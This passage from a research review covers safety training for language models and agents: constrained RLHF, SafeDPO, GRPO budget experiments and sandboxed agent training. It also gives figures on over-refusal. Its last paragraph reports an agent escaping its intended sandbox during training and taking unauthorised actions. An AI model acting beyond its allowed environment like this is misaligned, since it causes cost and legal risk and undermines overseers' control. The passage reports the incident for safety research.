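They then trained eight models with different weights. In six cases, the predicted safety improvement fell within the 95% confidence interval of the measured one. The other two models were safer than predicted. Training took about 15 hours per model on one A6000 graphics processor, whereas an earlier constrained method reportedly took 20 hours per run on a more powerful A100. The 25% reduction in training time is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different hardware and training set-ups.

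It also leaves out the human labels and computation that went into the reward and cost models. When no such models exist, Huang and colleagues offer another version that learns directly from human comparisons. It first trains one language model for helpfulness and another for safety, then uses both to train a third. This version performed slightly worse.

The formula describes an ideal policy, which a real network can only approximate. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which applies constrained training to writing database queries, proves that the resulting error depends mainly on how good this approximation is.

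A language model can answer the same prompt 128 times safely, so its developers already have something like the generative model that many of the theorems assume. Repeated sampling is harder for the vase robot, which would have to try 128 routes from the same starting point and might break a vase on any of them.

### Methods with fewer added parts

In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) object to the extra networks and training stages in earlier methods, and instead train directly on human comparisons. If people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO reverses the pair so that the safe answer is treated as the preferred one (*BSO*, 2026). This needs a safety label for each answer but no cost model. Kim and colleagues report much better safety with competitive helpfulness, for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

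Other work reuses existing components. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used published reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project to train a small language model on one consumer graphics processor. As with the robots' recovery policy, reuse spreads the work of building these models over more runs, but the benefit may not extend to a new kind of input. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, includes a new dataset labelled for helpfulness and safety.

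Safety training can also reduce performance on unrelated tasks, an effect developers call the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with general tasks, much as ESPO does for reward and safety. In the paper's tests, the method preserved general accuracy but used slightly more computation and memory per step. It performed almost as well with 40% of the data as with all of it.

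### Two ways to waste a safety budget

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. The model had two budgets, which let it help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. A separate model, which needed no training, scored the answers.

Han used GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to the same prompt and favours those with above-average scores. Each run had 80 updates, and each update used four answers to each of eight prompts, for a total of 2,560 answers per run.

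The scorer ranked answers well but overestimated how often the model refused. On a sample of harmless requests, it gave a refusal rate of 18% when the true rate was 2%. If a scorer overstates a rate by $b$, the Lagrangian method enforces a budget of $\varepsilon-b$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ was 10% and $b$ was 16 percentage points, so the enforced budget was −6%, which no model can meet. The weight against refusals kept rising, and the model still complied with too many harmful requests.

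About 200 labels per question, from another AI model, were enough to correct the scorer. The averages over three runs were:

| | Harmful answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts | Refusals of 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No budgets | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

Each run used the same number of generated answers, so the safety gain did not require a longer run. Accuracy on a general image test stayed close to its original 79%. The corrected model refused more harmless requests, but at most 2% of them on a larger set of 400. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests, without any training, reduced harmful answers to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the 100 harmless requests.

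Training required more than the 2,560 answers in the final run. To find useful prompts, Han generated four answers to each of 598 candidates, or 2,392 answers. Correcting the scorer required answers from an earlier run without budgets. If that run was equally long, the total was about 7,500 answers, nearly three times the number in the final run. Prompt selection would have been necessary even without the budgets, but the earlier run was an extra step for safety.

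The second problem comes from GRPO itself. Suppose an answer's score is $1-(1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that it is harmful. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation, which gives

$$-\frac{(1+\lambda)(p-\bar p)}{(1+\lambda)s_p}=-\frac{p-\bar p}{s_p},$$

where $\bar p$ and $s_p$ are the group's average and standard deviation of $p$. The weight cancels out, so raising it has no effect on these updates. In Han's tests, a model trained this way gave harmful answers 10.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% without budgets. The model with 4.8% in the table used a version that standardises reward and safety separately before applying the weight. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same remedy for a robot model that trains in a world model.

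### When harmful answers become rare

GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If all four answers are safe and receive the same safety score, they provide no information about how to become safer. Han therefore kept only the 130 prompts for which the original model gave at least one harmful and one harmless answer.

If each answer is harmful with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that a group of four contains both kinds is

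$$1-q^4-(1-q)^4.$$

A group of four answers has an 87.5% chance of containing both safe and harmful ones when half of all answers are harmful, but only a 3.9% chance when 1% are. Collecting 100 such mixed groups then takes about 10,000 answers instead of about 460. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) tested standard GRPO on harmful prompts with yes-or-no safety scores. It identified "advantage collapse", in which all answers in a group get the same score and so provide no training signal, as one of GRPO's two main failures.

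Each further improvement in safety can therefore require more interactions than the last. In a closed training run, the model's extra answers require more computation and perhaps more labelling, but they cause no real-world harm. Choosing difficult prompts reduces the number of answers needed because more of them are unsafe, just as steering a robot towards obstacles produced more examples of collisions.

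### Agents with access to real systems

An agent that uses tools can send a payment or delete a file. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot can cause harm only through its user. If an agent wrongly deletes one record per 10,000 actions, a training run of a million actions on a live database would destroy 100 records. Premise 3 applies in full to such training, as it does to training a physical robot.

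*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore says that agents must be trained in a sandbox, an isolated copy or imitation of the real system where their mistakes have no outside effects. As with a robot simulator, the agent's behaviour may not carry over to the real system if the copy is inaccurate.

Sandboxes shift much of the work of training to building environments. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the system described in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) for all the sandboxes in its reinforcement learning from V3.2 to V4.1. The company found it impractical to build so many environments by hand, so agents build them and an internal platform checks their quality.

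Judging an agent is also harder than judging a single answer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) notes that the correct action at each step usually has no label. It uses another language model to score each whole sequence of actions, which avoids labelling every step but shows less precisely where the agent went wrong.

Making agents safer does not always make them less useful either. Sha, Tian and colleagues trained agents in a sandbox to resist malicious users and malicious tool outputs (*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The agents became significantly more resistant to both and still performed well on harmless tasks.

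The effects of safety training can also last through later training for other purposes. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, agents using tools simulated by a language model kept 84% of their safety gains after further training on helpfulness alone. Developers may therefore not have to repeat all the safety training after each later stage. But if every stage preserved the same share, 59% of the gains would remain after three stages.

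A sandbox protects outside systems only if it contains the agent. *The Missing Half* (2026) found that several public code repositories for training programming agents had no sandbox, and that developers may loosen restrictions so that tools work. During reinforcement learning, the ROME agent described in *Let It Flow* (2025) took unauthorised actions outside its intended sandbox, which increased operating expenses and created legal risks.
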